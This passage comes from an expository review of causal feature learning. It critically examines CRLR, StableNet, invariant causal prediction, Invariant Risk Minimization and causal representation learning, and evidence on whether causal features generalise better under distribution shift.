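| Dog | 0.727 | 0.586 | 0.574 | 0.389 |
| Flower | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.681 | 0.635 |
| Horse | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.435 | 0.404 |
| Train | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.448 |
| Tree | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.620 | 0.618 |

CRLR had the highest accuracy and F1 in eight of the ten categories. Logistic regression had higher accuracy for bridges, and the support vector machine had a higher F1 for churches. CRLR's largest gain in accuracy was 14 percentage points, for dogs, compared with an average of two points across the other nine categories. Each category had only one test context, and Shen and colleagues give no margins of error, so small differences such as the one for trees mean little.

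They also measured how much the average features of the training and test pictures differed in each category. CRLR's relative gain in F1 tended to be larger where the difference was larger, with dogs at one extreme and churches near the other. This would be expected if the method works by reducing reliance on the surroundings, though ten categories can only suggest such a pattern. A test on advertising data showed a similar pattern. When trained on users in their twenties, CRLR did about as well as its rivals on users of that age and better on older groups.

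The two-step method separates the choice of features from the training of the classifier, so it tests whether a list of causal features is enough. It beat plain logistic regression on accuracy in only four of the ten categories, and on F1 only for dogs. Shen and colleagues conclude that selection and training have to happen together, and they note that the two-step method is sensitive to the threshold for calling a feature causal. CRLR's gains may instead have come mostly from reweighting the pictures, and the selected features may not have been especially good.

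In a second image test, each method trained on pictures from one of four sources, such as Amazon's product photographs or a webcam, and classified pictures from another. Mean accuracy over the 12 pairings was 0.895 for CRLR, 0.888 for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, and 0.810 for logistic regression without the penalty. So a penalty with no causal content improved on plain logistic regression nearly as much as CRLR did.

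### The evidence from five visual words

To compare interpretability, Shen and colleagues took the five visual words that CRLR ranked highest in a category and the five that ordinary logistic regression ranked highest, and drew coloured boxes where they occurred in the pictures. They show examples from four of the ten categories, citing lack of space. They report that most of CRLR's features lie on the main object, whereas many of those chosen by logistic regression lie in the surroundings. They acknowledge that CRLR picked background features in two of the pictures of trains, and suggest that the training and test pictures in that category differed too little for the regularizer to have much effect.

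The boxes make the claim easy to grasp and show where some features fall in some pictures, but readers cannot tell whether the published examples are typical. Nobody counted how often the top features fell on the object across the whole test set, although Lopez-Paz and colleagues had published a way to score the location of features a year earlier. Nobody asked raters to judge the boxes without knowing which method had produced them.

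The top five visual words may also account for only a small part of the total score, because logistic regression adds up the contributions of every word with a non-zero coefficient. Even when all five are on the dog, many smaller contributions may come from the grass.

The words also may not correspond to the nose and fur that Shen and colleagues mention. A visual word is a group of similar patterns of light and dark, and a pattern that falls on the nose in one picture may fall on a wheel or a pebble in another. Only a check over many pictures could establish that a word consistently marks noses. Both models use the same vocabulary and the same simple sum, so neither is easier to compute by hand. CRLR's advantage, if it has one, is that its important words are where people expect them. No user tried to use the boxes to predict the classifier's answers or find its mistakes.

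The comparison also left out *convolutional networks*, the many-layered networks that dominated image classification at the time. Shen and colleagues explain that they had only thousands of pictures, too few to train such a network from scratch. They rejected networks already trained on millions of pictures because that training would have included almost every context. Both reasons are sensible, but the result still covers only a kind of classifier whose features are unusually easy to identify.

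### Causal features, or only decorrelated ones?

CRLR's coefficients measure causal effects only if the features include every confounder. Shen and colleagues state this assumption, as do Kuang and colleagues for a related method, but neither team tested it on photographs. Kuang and colleagues also concede that some of their "causal" variables, such as the ears, noses and whiskers of cats, might be better described as structurally related to the outcome.

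Noses are a problem for the causal reading however the label was produced. If the label records which animal was there, the nose is anticausal, and a method that estimated causal effects correctly would give it a coefficient of zero. But CRLR gives features on the object large coefficients, and Shen and colleagues count this as a success. If the label records an annotator's answer, the features must capture everything in the picture that influenced the annotator, and visual words leave out much of it, such as the animal's outline.

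A calculation with the first set of 100 dogs and 100 cats shows what happens when the features leave something out. Grass appears in 90% of the dog pictures and 10% of the cat pictures. We assume the nose detector fires at the same two rates whatever the ground looks like.

| Features in the picture | Pictures | Dogs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nose and grass | 82 | 81 (99%) |
| Nose only | 18 | 9 (50%) |
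| Grass only | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Neither | 82 | 1 (1%) |

Balancing can make the four kinds of picture count equally without changing the share of dogs within each kind, because the weights depend only on the features. After perfect balancing, adding grass to a picture still raises the share of dogs by 49 percentage points, from 50% to 99% if there is a nose and from 1% to 50% if there is not. Adding a nose raises it by the same amount. Grass had no effect on the label in the toy training set only because the nose detector there made no mistakes. With an imperfect detector, the balanced data give no reason to prefer the nose over grass.

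Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, work out what methods of this family find in general. They count CRLR as a member, and two of them, Shen and Cui, had worked on CRLR. They define the *minimal stable variable set* as the smallest set of features S for which

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

where X is the full set of features and Y is the label. In words, once the features in S are known, the others do not change the expected label. Xu and colleagues prove that, with infinite data and weights that make all the features independent, every feature outside this set gets a coefficient of zero. For each feature inside it, there are weights that give it a non-zero coefficient.

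This definition refers only to what predicts the label in the training data, not to causes, so the set amounts to the predictive features minus the redundant ones. Xu and colleagues show that it is always part of the Markov boundary, which is the smallest Markov blanket. The set consists of the label's direct causes if the data were generated by Y = f(S) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of all the features. In the example with 200 animals, that condition fails, and the minimal stable variable set contains both the nose and the grass.

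The guarantee of stability also has conditions. Xu and colleagues assume that the mix of features may change between training and use, but that the probability of the label given all the features does not. This assumption is false at the ski resort, where equal numbers of dogs and cats stood on the few patches of grass. A picture with both a nose and grass shows a dog 99% of the time in the training set but only 90% at the resort. They also assume that every combination of feature values can occur in training. Even 50 visual words have over a thousand trillion combinations, so any real collection of pictures can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

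Experiments on artificial data cannot show whether these assumptions hold for photographs. Shen and colleagues generated labels from a known set of causal variables. Xu and colleagues did the same, using ten features, five of which determined the outcome. In their tests, two reweighting methods identified those five more accurately than ordinary feature selection did. All the methods got worse as the spurious correlation grew stronger, which is when users would need them most.

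The accuracy results for CRLR therefore don't require a causal explanation. Reweighting gives rare combinations, such as a dog in snow, more weight, and this alone can reduce a classifier's reliance on grass. This is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining features are causes. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani et al., 2025) doesn't assume that every confounder has been measured, but its method looks for features that cause a model's predictions and doesn't determine what causes the label.

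### From visual words to deep networks

Researchers now call this line of work *stable learning*. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) says that most of these methods first find weights for the training examples that decorrelate the features, then train on the weighted examples. The stated goal is uniformly good performance on unknown test data. Kuang and colleagues had already defined a measure for this goal, *stability error*, which is the standard deviation of a model's errors across environments. They did not offer a similar measure for interpretability. Their method also compresses the features with a neural network before balancing them, so the balanced quantities are blends of the original features and have no obvious names.

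Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, applied the idea to convolutional networks with a method called StableNet. The network learns its own features from the pixels. Zhang and colleagues wanted to decorrelate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones, but the labels do not show which are which, so they decorrelate all the features, which they call a conservative solution.

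Removing ordinary correlation is not enough for a deep network, because two features can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if x is spread evenly around zero, x and x² have no correlation, although x determines x². StableNet passes each feature through several randomly chosen cosine functions, because correlations between the transformed values usually reveal dependence that ordinary correlation misses. It then looks for weights on the pictures that remove those correlations. Because networks train on small batches of pictures, StableNet also keeps a running record of earlier features and weights, and balances each new batch together with that record.

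Unlike CRLR, StableNet was tested against convolutional networks. One test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. Each network trained on three styles and then classified pictures in the fourth. One training style had five times as many pictures as each of the other two. StableNet's accuracy averaged 79.7% over the four test styles, compared with 72.9% for an ordinary network of the same design and 76.1% for RSC, the next-best method. When the training styles were similar in size, RSC was slightly ahead, at 85.2% to 84.7%.

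The networks in these tests were pretrained on a huge general image collection, so Shen and colleagues' objection to such networks applies. A test on NICO, a collection of 19 categories in ten contexts each, avoids this objection because the networks were trained from scratch. StableNet scored 59.8%, RSC 57.6% and the ordinary network 51.7%.

Another experiment placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit appeared most often on one background, which was paired with a different digit in testing. When half of a digit's training images had its most common background, StableNet classified 95.3% of test images correctly. When 95% of them did, its accuracy fell to 75.5%, while an ordinary network's fell from 93.8% to 66.1%. The background misled StableNet less than the ordinary network, but the drop suggests that StableNet still used it.

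Zhang and colleagues present saliency maps as evidence of which parts of an image the network uses. In one example, where most of the training dogs were in water, the ordinary network's map lights up on both the dog and the water, while StableNet's lights up mostly on the dog. They chose a type of map that depends on what the network has learned and not just on its design. But the maps are again selected examples without a score, and they convey less than the boxes around visual words did. A bright patch on a dog's head shows where changing pixels would alter the answer, but the network might be responding to the nose, the outline of the ears or the texture of the fur.

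StableNet also doesn't make the features easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues contrast it with *disentanglement*, which forces each feature to represent a separate property. StableNet reweights the images and, according to them, doesn't change what the features mean. A feature that no one could name before reweighting will probably be just as hard to name afterwards.

### Counting the selected words

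Text classification has an advantage here because its features are words, which people can already read. *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification* (Shan, Foulds and Pan, 2020) used this advantage to quantify a claim that the image studies had judged only by eye.

Their method takes each word in turn as the treatment. It pairs every document that contains the word with a similar document that does not, and keeps the word if the labels of the paired documents differ more than chance would explain. Moraffah and colleagues describe a forerunner from 2017 that paired documents by their estimated probability of containing the word. Shan and colleagues argue that pairing by this probability works badly with thousands of words, so they first summarise each document by a few topics or other hidden factors and then look for documents with similar summaries.

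They tested this on film reviews, labelled positive or negative by the reviewer's rating, and on 54 State of the Union speeches, labelled by whether the president's approval rose afterwards. The best version of their method used topics. Its top five words for positive film reviews were "great", "love", "pleasure", "enjoy" and "hollywood". Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which uses only correlation, gave "think", "hollywood", "way", "millionaire" and "bet", and it listed "woman" among the top negative words.

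So far this is the same kind of evidence as the boxes on the dogs. But Shan and colleagues also used a psychological dictionary to sort the top 100 words from each method into categories such as emotion, social life and personal concerns. One would expect emotion to matter most in judging whether a review is favourable.

| Method | Emotion words, film reviews | Emotion words, speeches |
|---|---|---|
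| Causal, matching on topics | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| Causal, matching on estimated probability | 19.6% | 15.6% |
| Causal, matching on distance between documents | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| L1 penalty (correlation only) | 13.1% | 17.6% |

On film reviews, all three causal methods selected a slightly larger share of emotion words than the L1 penalty did. The published percentages fit counts of 17 out of 94 for topic matching and 11 out of 84 for the L1 penalty, a gap that chance could easily produce. On the speeches, the L1 penalty ranked second of the four methods.

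Shan and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the top five words from distance matching, which for positive reviews were "mass", "trust", "doubt", "attack" and "delight". Across 100 words, however, distance matching selected the same share of emotion words as topic matching, whose top five had looked sensible. A short list chosen for display can evidently make a method look better or worse than it is.

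The measure is still weak, because it records whether the selected words belong to a category the researchers expected, and a classifier could use emotion words in ways no reader would anticipate. Shan and colleagues also report a "stability" score, on which topic matching did best. This score measures how close a method's percentages are to the average of all four methods, three of which were causal, so it favours the causal methods. It does not indicate how the words would perform on new kinds of document.

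The accuracy results add little support. With 400 film reviews for training and tuning, topic matching had an F1 score of 0.655, compared with 0.652 for the L1 penalty. With 1,000 reviews, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The gap was wider on the speeches, where topic matching scored 0.783 and the L1 penalty 0.724, but there were only 54 speeches.

To check whether their method selects causes, Shan and colleagues tested some versions of it on artificial data where the true causes were known. They measured how often a true cause ranked above an irrelevant feature, which would happen half the time by guessing. Among the versions that had to find their own matches, the best succeeded 68% of the time when given the correct number of hidden factors and 54% when given the wrong number. They did not test topic matching this way.

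The film reviews have the same problem as the dog's nose. A reviewer who enjoyed a film gives it a high rating and writes "great", so the word is more plausibly an effect of the opinion behind the label than a cause of it. A president's speech, however, comes before the poll, so its words could in principle change the result. The causal methods selected more of the expected words where the words were probably effects, and showed no consistent advantage where they might have been causes.

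## Can causal features be found from images and labels alone?

If every dog in a training set stands on grass and every cat sits on a carpet, a classifier that detects dogs and one that detects grass will give the same answer for every picture in the set. More pictures collected in the same way would not distinguish the two classifiers.

A few exceptions are not enough to identify the causal feature. In the earlier example of 100 dogs and 100 cats, the nose detector and grass each picked out 90 dogs and 10 cats, so no calculation on those 200 pictures could show which feature belongs to the dog.

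The ski resort distinguished the two features, because the nose detector worked equally well there but grass no longer predicted dogs. Researchers therefore collect data from several environments and record where each picture came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that standard practice discards this record. For example, the digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The methods that grew out of comparing environments need a record of where each image came from, in addition to the images and labels.

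### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison of environments into a statistical procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. They assume that in every environment

Y = g(S, ε)

where S stands for the label's direct causes and ε for noise that is independent of them. The function g and the distribution of the noise must be the same everywhere. The environments may differ in any other way, provided that nothing interferes with the label itself.

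The procedure tests every subset of the features for this property and reports only the features common to all the subsets that pass. If the true set of causes passes, every reported feature must belong to it. A test with a 5% error rate rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, so the procedure reports a false cause at most 5% of the time. With a single environment it reports nothing, because the empty set passes too.

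The two collections of dogs and cats, each with 100 of either animal, show how this works.

| Features used | Dogs among pictures with those features, first collection | Same, ski resort | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Nose | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Grass | 90% | 50% | No |
| Nose and grass | 99% | 90% | No |

The procedure eliminates grass, but it also leaves out the nose, because the empty set passes too and shares no features with any other set. Leaving out the nose is correct if the label is the animal itself, since a nose is an effect of there being a dog.

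The result can change if the label is an annotator's answer. Suppose annotators in every environment answer "dog" for 90% of pictures with a visible nose and 10% of pictures without one. If the nose is visible in 50% of pictures in one environment and 10% in another, the share of "dog" answers is 50% in the first and 18% in the second. The empty set then fails and the nose passes, so the procedure reports the nose, provided that grass alone fails.

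Peters and colleagues demonstrate the method on gene activity, where the variables already have names. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in experiments that interfered with other genes than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set of predictors fails. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they find no significant difference. The procedure therefore reports YPL273W unless some set without it also passes.

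Pixels are much less suitable. The same pixel can fall on a nose in one picture and on grass in the next, so it has no fixed causal role to discover. There are also far too many subsets to test, since even a 14-by-14 grid has 196 pixels and therefore 2¹⁹⁶ subsets.

### Invariant Risk Minimization and the coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* replaces the search through subsets with training. The method of the same name, IRM, learns a *representation* Φ, which turns a picture into one or more numbers, and a final classifier w, which turns those numbers into an answer. Its objective is to

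minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e

where Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. If Φ passes on the grass, the best w for the first collection puts a high weight on it and the best w for the ski resort does not. No single w is best in both, so the constraint rules that Φ out.

This problem is hard to solve directly, because checking the constraint means training a new classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

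minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Φ now gives a single score for each image. The slope measures whether making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the scores are badly scaled there and the penalty is positive. The setting λ controls the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

The best-known test of the method uses MNIST digits coloured red or green. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but 25% of the labels are flipped at random. The colour matches the resulting label except in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A rule based on colour alone is therefore right for 80% and 90% of the images in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment. A rule that identifies every digit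 correctly is right for 75% of the images in all three.

| Training method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalty can be worked out by hand in a simplified version where the label is +1 or −1 and the error is half the squared difference between score and label. The best score based on colour is ±0.8 in one environment and ±0.6 in the other. A compromise of ±0.7 is too small for the first and too large for the second, which gives slopes of −0.07 and +0.07 and a total penalty of 0.0098λ. The best score based on the digit is ±0.5 in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The total error is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for the digit, so the digit has the lower sum of error and penalty once λ exceeds about 24.

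The accuracy table makes IRM look better than it should in one respect. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that IRM's developers used the test environment to choose its settings, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings for both methods at random, IRM still had clearly lower test error. But the IRM network that did best on the training objective, which someone with no pictures from the test environment would have picked, had a higher test error than a rule that always gives a score of zero.

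### Unstable features that pass

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each image is a function of invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. When that function and the representation IRM learns are both linear, the solution to the IRM objective ignores the environmental features only if there are more environments than environmental features.

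The reason is that unstable features can add up to a stable one. Suppose that for dogs, the greenness of the ground averages 3 in one environment and 1 in another, while the brightness of the sky averages 1 and 3. For cats, the averages are the negatives of these. Neither feature has a constant relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for dogs and −4 for cats in both environments, so if its spread is also the same, it satisfies the constraint. In a third environment where both features average −1 for dogs and 1 for cats, the sum averages −2 for dogs and 2 for cats, which reverses its relation to the label. Adding that environment to the training data would reveal that the sum is unstable, but with 50 background features it would take 51 environments to reveal every such combination. A photograph has far more than 50 background features, and researchers seldom have more than a handful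 of environments.

Real images are nonlinear functions of their contents, and *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives no guarantee for nonlinear functions. The paper describes an attempt to extend its theorem to them but leaves the problem for future work. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a general guarantee for the penalised version is impossible without environments that cover nearly everything the classifier might be given. They construct a classifier that uses the environmental features everywhere except near the training data. With 100 environmental features, one such classifier differs from the truly invariant one on fewer than four training pictures in a million, so its penalty is almost zero. If the background correlations reverse in a new environment far enough from the training ones, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

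This proves that such a classifier exists, though ordinary training procedures may not find it. Its existence means that a low penalty on the training environments is not proof that a network has discarded the background.

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that does not depend on the number of features. They reduced each coloured digit to two values, one for the digit and one for the colour, and changed the flip rates so that the label disagrees with the digit 10% of the time, and with the colour 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The digit predicts the label better than the colour does in both, so this should be an easy case. In the test environment, the label disagrees with the colour 90% of the time. The table gives half the mean squared error, so lower is better.

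| Solution | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant (digit only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest error with zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The solution with zero penalty relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. It gives the class indicated by the digit a score of 0.96 when the colour agrees and 0.29 when it disagrees. The correct scores are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The solution is therefore overconfident when digit and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. Shrinking every score would reduce one error and increase the other, and these effects cancel exactly in both environments. The penalty is zero because it only measures errors that rescaling all the scores would reduce.

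More training environments would not help if the colour were wrong less than 28% of the time in each of them. All three solutions give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so the problem affects the confidence of the answers but not their accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images coloured at these rates, IRM and ordinary training had about the same test error.

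*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) contrasts two kinds of methods that select from a list of variables. *Invariant causal prediction* requires the whole distribution of the noise to match across environments. Other methods, including IRM in this setting, require only the coefficients to match. These less strict methods may accept more sets of features and need stronger conditions to identify the causes.

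### Stable features that are not causes

Better mathematics could remove some of these failures, but even a perfect test of invariance would accept some features that are not part of the object. Suppose 80% of dogs and 2% of cats wear a leash in the park, on the beach and at the ski resort. The leash predicts "dog" equally well in all three places, so it is invariant across the training environments, but a classifier that relies on it will miss strays. The images contain no sign of this problem. Someone has to know that dogs can go without leashes, and then collect images from an environment where they do.

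*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical parallel. Two causes of skin cancer form an invariant set of features for predicting the disease in two groups of patients. If one symptom happens to have the same relation to the disease in both groups, adding it produces another invariant set, which may well predict better even though the symptom is an effect of the disease.

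Arguments for treating invariance as a sign of causation often rely on examples in which the invariant feature is also the cause. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses one from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. A regression of Y on X₁ has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression of Y on X₂ alone has a coefficient of 0.95 when X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10, and 0.98 when they each have a variance of 20. Only the cause is therefore invariant. But the coefficient on X₂ changes only because the variance of Y differs between the environments. A dog's nose is also an effect, but its relation to the label was the same in both collections because each had equal numbers of dogs and cats.

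The coloured digits have the same ambiguity. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes the original construction as one where a person labels the digit, noise corrupts the label, and the resulting label determines the colour, so the digit is a cause of the label and the colour is an effect. Kamath and colleagues generate the label first and derive both the digit and the colour from it, and note that the two procedures are equivalent. The data can therefore have the same statistics whether the digit causes the label or the label causes the digit. Rosenfeld and colleagues say of their own model that these directions are "a priori indistinguishable". IRM can ignore the colour without establishing which direction is correct.

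*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes are the unique smallest invariant set, but only under certain conditions on the environments. It criticizes researchers for bundling several separate conditions into the phrase "sufficiently diverse", although any one can fail while the others hold. With finite data, the non-invariant sets must also violate invariance by enough for a test to detect.

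*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that any solution to the IRM objective recovers the causal features, given "sufficient environment diversity", and cites *Invariant Risk Minimization* for the proof. The theorem in *Invariant Risk Minimization* applies only to linear models, a restriction the 2026 statement omits.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* by Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) shows more clearly how demanding a requirement for diversity can be. One of their sufficient conditions is that the training environments together contain every combination of causal and spurious factors. For dogs and cats, this would mean every kind of animal in every kind of surroundings, with and without a leash. They conclude that nobody can verify the sufficient conditions with only a few training environments.

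Varied environments may not be enough to identify causal features. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a way to identify the causal features of a classifier after training. Its guarantee for linear models requires the environments to lie at unequal distances from a reference environment. If the shift is +1 in one environment, −1 in another and 0 in the reference, the first two are equally far from the reference and the method's measure is zero, even though an engineer might choose these three environments for their contrast. The method also can't diagnose a feature to which the classifier gives no weight.

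A few labelled pictures from the new environment would be more informative than further assumptions. Kostin and colleagues study this in linear regression, where the algorithm chooses from a list of feature sets that may be invariant. If the best set predicts better than the others in the new environment by a margin Δ, choosing it reliably takes a number of labelled examples roughly proportional to 1/Δ. No algorithm can choose it reliably if there are too few examples for that margin. A handful of labelled pictures of strays could therefore rule out a classifier that depended heavily on leashes, though this would show only that the leash was a poor predictor in that environment.

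### Recovering the variables behind the pixels

*Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests that causal relations in a photograph hold between the things photographed, not between pixels. Causal representation learning, a research programme that Schölkopf and others set out in 2021, aims to recover those things as separate variables, such as the animal's shape, the ground and the light, along with the causal relations between them. An invariant classifier needs only one score that reliably predicts the label. If causal representation learning worked, someone could ask how the picture would change if the ground changed and the animal did not.

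The difficulty is *identifiability*. A variable is identifiable if no other set of hidden variables could have produced the same data. Suppose nose length and ear length vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, then also vary independently and follow bell curves with that spread. No amount of data generated from these two lengths alone would let a program determine whether the hidden variables are the lengths themselves or their scaled sum and difference.

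Identifiability theorems avoid this problem by adding assumptions. They commonly assume that the hidden variables can be worked out from the image, so that scenes that differ in relevant ways never look identical. This assumption fails when, for example, a tail is hidden behind a tree. The theorems also require information about how the variables change, such as data from environments or interventions that affect only some of them. Many also assume a particular family of probability distributions.

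The stronger theorems then show that each variable can be recovered separately, but without its name, its place in the list or its scale. For example, variable 17 might rise, fall or follow some curve as noses get longer. A person would still have to look at many pictures to discover that it was related to noses. Weaker theorems show only that a group of variables can be recovered, mixed together in an unknown way.

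*Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that any reversible transformation of the representation gives an equally good solution, provided that the final classifier undoes it, so IRM does not fully determine the representation. If a classifier adds nose length to ear length, for instance, its representation could contain those two lengths or their sum and difference, and its answers would be identical in every environment. The practical version of IRM reduces the representation to a single score, which might be perfectly invariant and still show a reader only how strongly the network favours one answer.

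Even a fully successful method would recover only the variables that generated the images, and these need not match human concepts, just as the visual causes defined by Chalupka and colleagues need not. For interpretability, the theorems can provide at most a stable set of variables that people can try to name.

Researchers working with real photographs call features causal more freely than the theorems justify. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, train a network with two branches, one for "causal" features of the object and one for features of the visual style, and penalise statistical dependence between them. They acknowledge that, even with this penalty, several different causal features could fit the same data. To narrow the choice, they split the branches early in the network and randomly alter the style of the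 images, assuming that this leaves the causal feature unchanged.

Chen and colleagues offer two-dimensional maps of the network's features for PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) as evidence that the basic penalty separates the two kinds of feature. With ordinary training, the points from different styles form visibly separate groups, but with the penalty they mix. This is reasonable evidence that the features carry less information about style, but it doesn't show that they are causes. A leash detector would pass the same check if leashes appeared equally often in all four styles. Altering the style would not remove the leash either.

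No one has therefore demonstrated that the features these methods find are causal. *Invariant causal prediction* offers a stated error rate, but only for named variables and under assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. Studies of deep networks trained on photographs usually show only that a feature's relation to the label changed little across the environments the researchers chose. Showing that the feature causes an annotator's answer requires intervening on the image itself, as Chalupka and colleagues did with handwritten digits.

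## Do causal features hold up better when conditions change?

Nobody can yet reliably extract causal features from photographs, but researchers can still study how much such features would help. One way is to use data whose features already have names, so that experts can pick out the causes. Researchers can then compare a model trained on only the causes with one trained on all the features.

### The argument and its conditions

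If the label is the same function of its direct causes and noise in every environment, as invariant causal prediction assumes, a model that has learned the function will predict equally well in all of them, however far the features move. A model that also relies on effects of the label, or on features that merely accompany it, may go wrong by any amount. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, write this result as

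θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(Z))]

where Y is the label, Z the features, θ the model's coefficients, and Q any environment that interventions on the features could produce. In words, the coefficients of the causal equation have the smallest worst-case error.

The argument has four conditions:

- The features include every direct cause of the label.
- The change of environment leaves the label's own mechanism alone.
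- No hidden variable influences both the label and its recorded causes.
- The model has learned the mechanism accurately for the feature values it will meet, including values that were rare in training.

The first condition fails if a photograph's label is the animal itself, while the last condition is the main concern if the label is an annotator's answer.

Even when all four conditions hold, the guarantee concerns the worst possible environment, which may be very different from the one where a model is used. Nastl and Hardt note that other models can have much lower error when the change is mild. In their experiments on artificial data, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift.

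### Sixteen tasks with named features

Nastl and Hardt then tested how causal features perform on real data, using tables of facts about people, not images. The 16 tasks came from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and included predicting a person's income and whether a patient would die in hospital. Each dataset came divided into environments, which for diabetes were groups of people defined by race.

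Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was very unlikely to affect it. Their wider "arguably causal" group also included features that affect the outcome but that the outcome may affect in turn, and features with a plausible but uncertain effect on the outcome. They also marked anticausal features where they found them.

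The diabetes data had 25 features. Four counted as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. The wider group of 17 included obesity and diet. A poor diet can contribute to diabetes, but a diagnosis can also lead people to change what they eat. Six features were anticausal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, since treatment costs encourage people to get insured.

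For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for changing environments. They chose the settings using data from the training environments only. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained models.

In all 16 tasks, the models with access to every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new one, within the margin of error. Models using the wider group of causal features also did at least as well as those using the strict group in every task. The accuracies plotted for the new environment span about 20 percentage points for income but only about one for diabetes, even including a model that always gives the same answer.

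A causal model might still lose less accuracy when conditions change, even if it starts with less. Nastl and Hardt measured this with the *shift gap*, the accuracy in the new environment minus the accuracy in the training environments. In seven tasks, the models using all features lost significantly less accuracy than the strictly causal ones. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

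In seven of the 16 tasks, the strictly causal models did essentially the same. Such a model's accuracy changes only when the outcome becomes more or less common, so a small drop is little evidence about the features. A short list of causes can also be a poor guide to a model. In the hospital example, the strict list had five of the 7,491 features, which made it far easier to read, but the resulting model barely used them.

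The results for anticausal features, which are effects of the label, are the most relevant to the dog's nose example. In the five tasks that had such features, models using them alone did no better in the training environments than a model that always gives the same answer, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

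IRM and four related methods look for stability automatically, but in the eight tasks with enough training environments, they never improved on ordinary models trained on the wider causal group. Invariant causal prediction, which also looks for stability automatically, returned features in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

They also checked whether a few mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider group, and tested 500 random subsets of features per task, which took another 468,000 models. The only exceptions came from the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. In that task, every random subset that beat the full set left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. The skill clearly affects whether the answer is right, so dropping a cause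 improved the predictions here.

Nastl and Hardt suggest that using all available features might work if environments differ only in how common each combination of features is. The best prediction for each combination is then the same everywhere, so a model that is nearly optimal in one environment will be nearly optimal in the others. They also doubt that causal relations are as universal as the argument for stability requires. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

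### Were the causal features stable to begin with?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features in the study did not behave as causes should. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of *concept shift*, a change in the relation between features and outcome from one environment to another, for three of the tasks where causal models had fallen furthest behind. In the income task, place of birth and race were classed as causal but shifted a great deal. The same was true of age and difficulty with seeing in the public health insurance task. Many features classed as non-causal barely shifted.

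Models using all the features could therefore use stable information that the causal models left out. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or missed hidden confounders. On this reading, the study did not meet the theory's conditions, so its results do not count against the theory.

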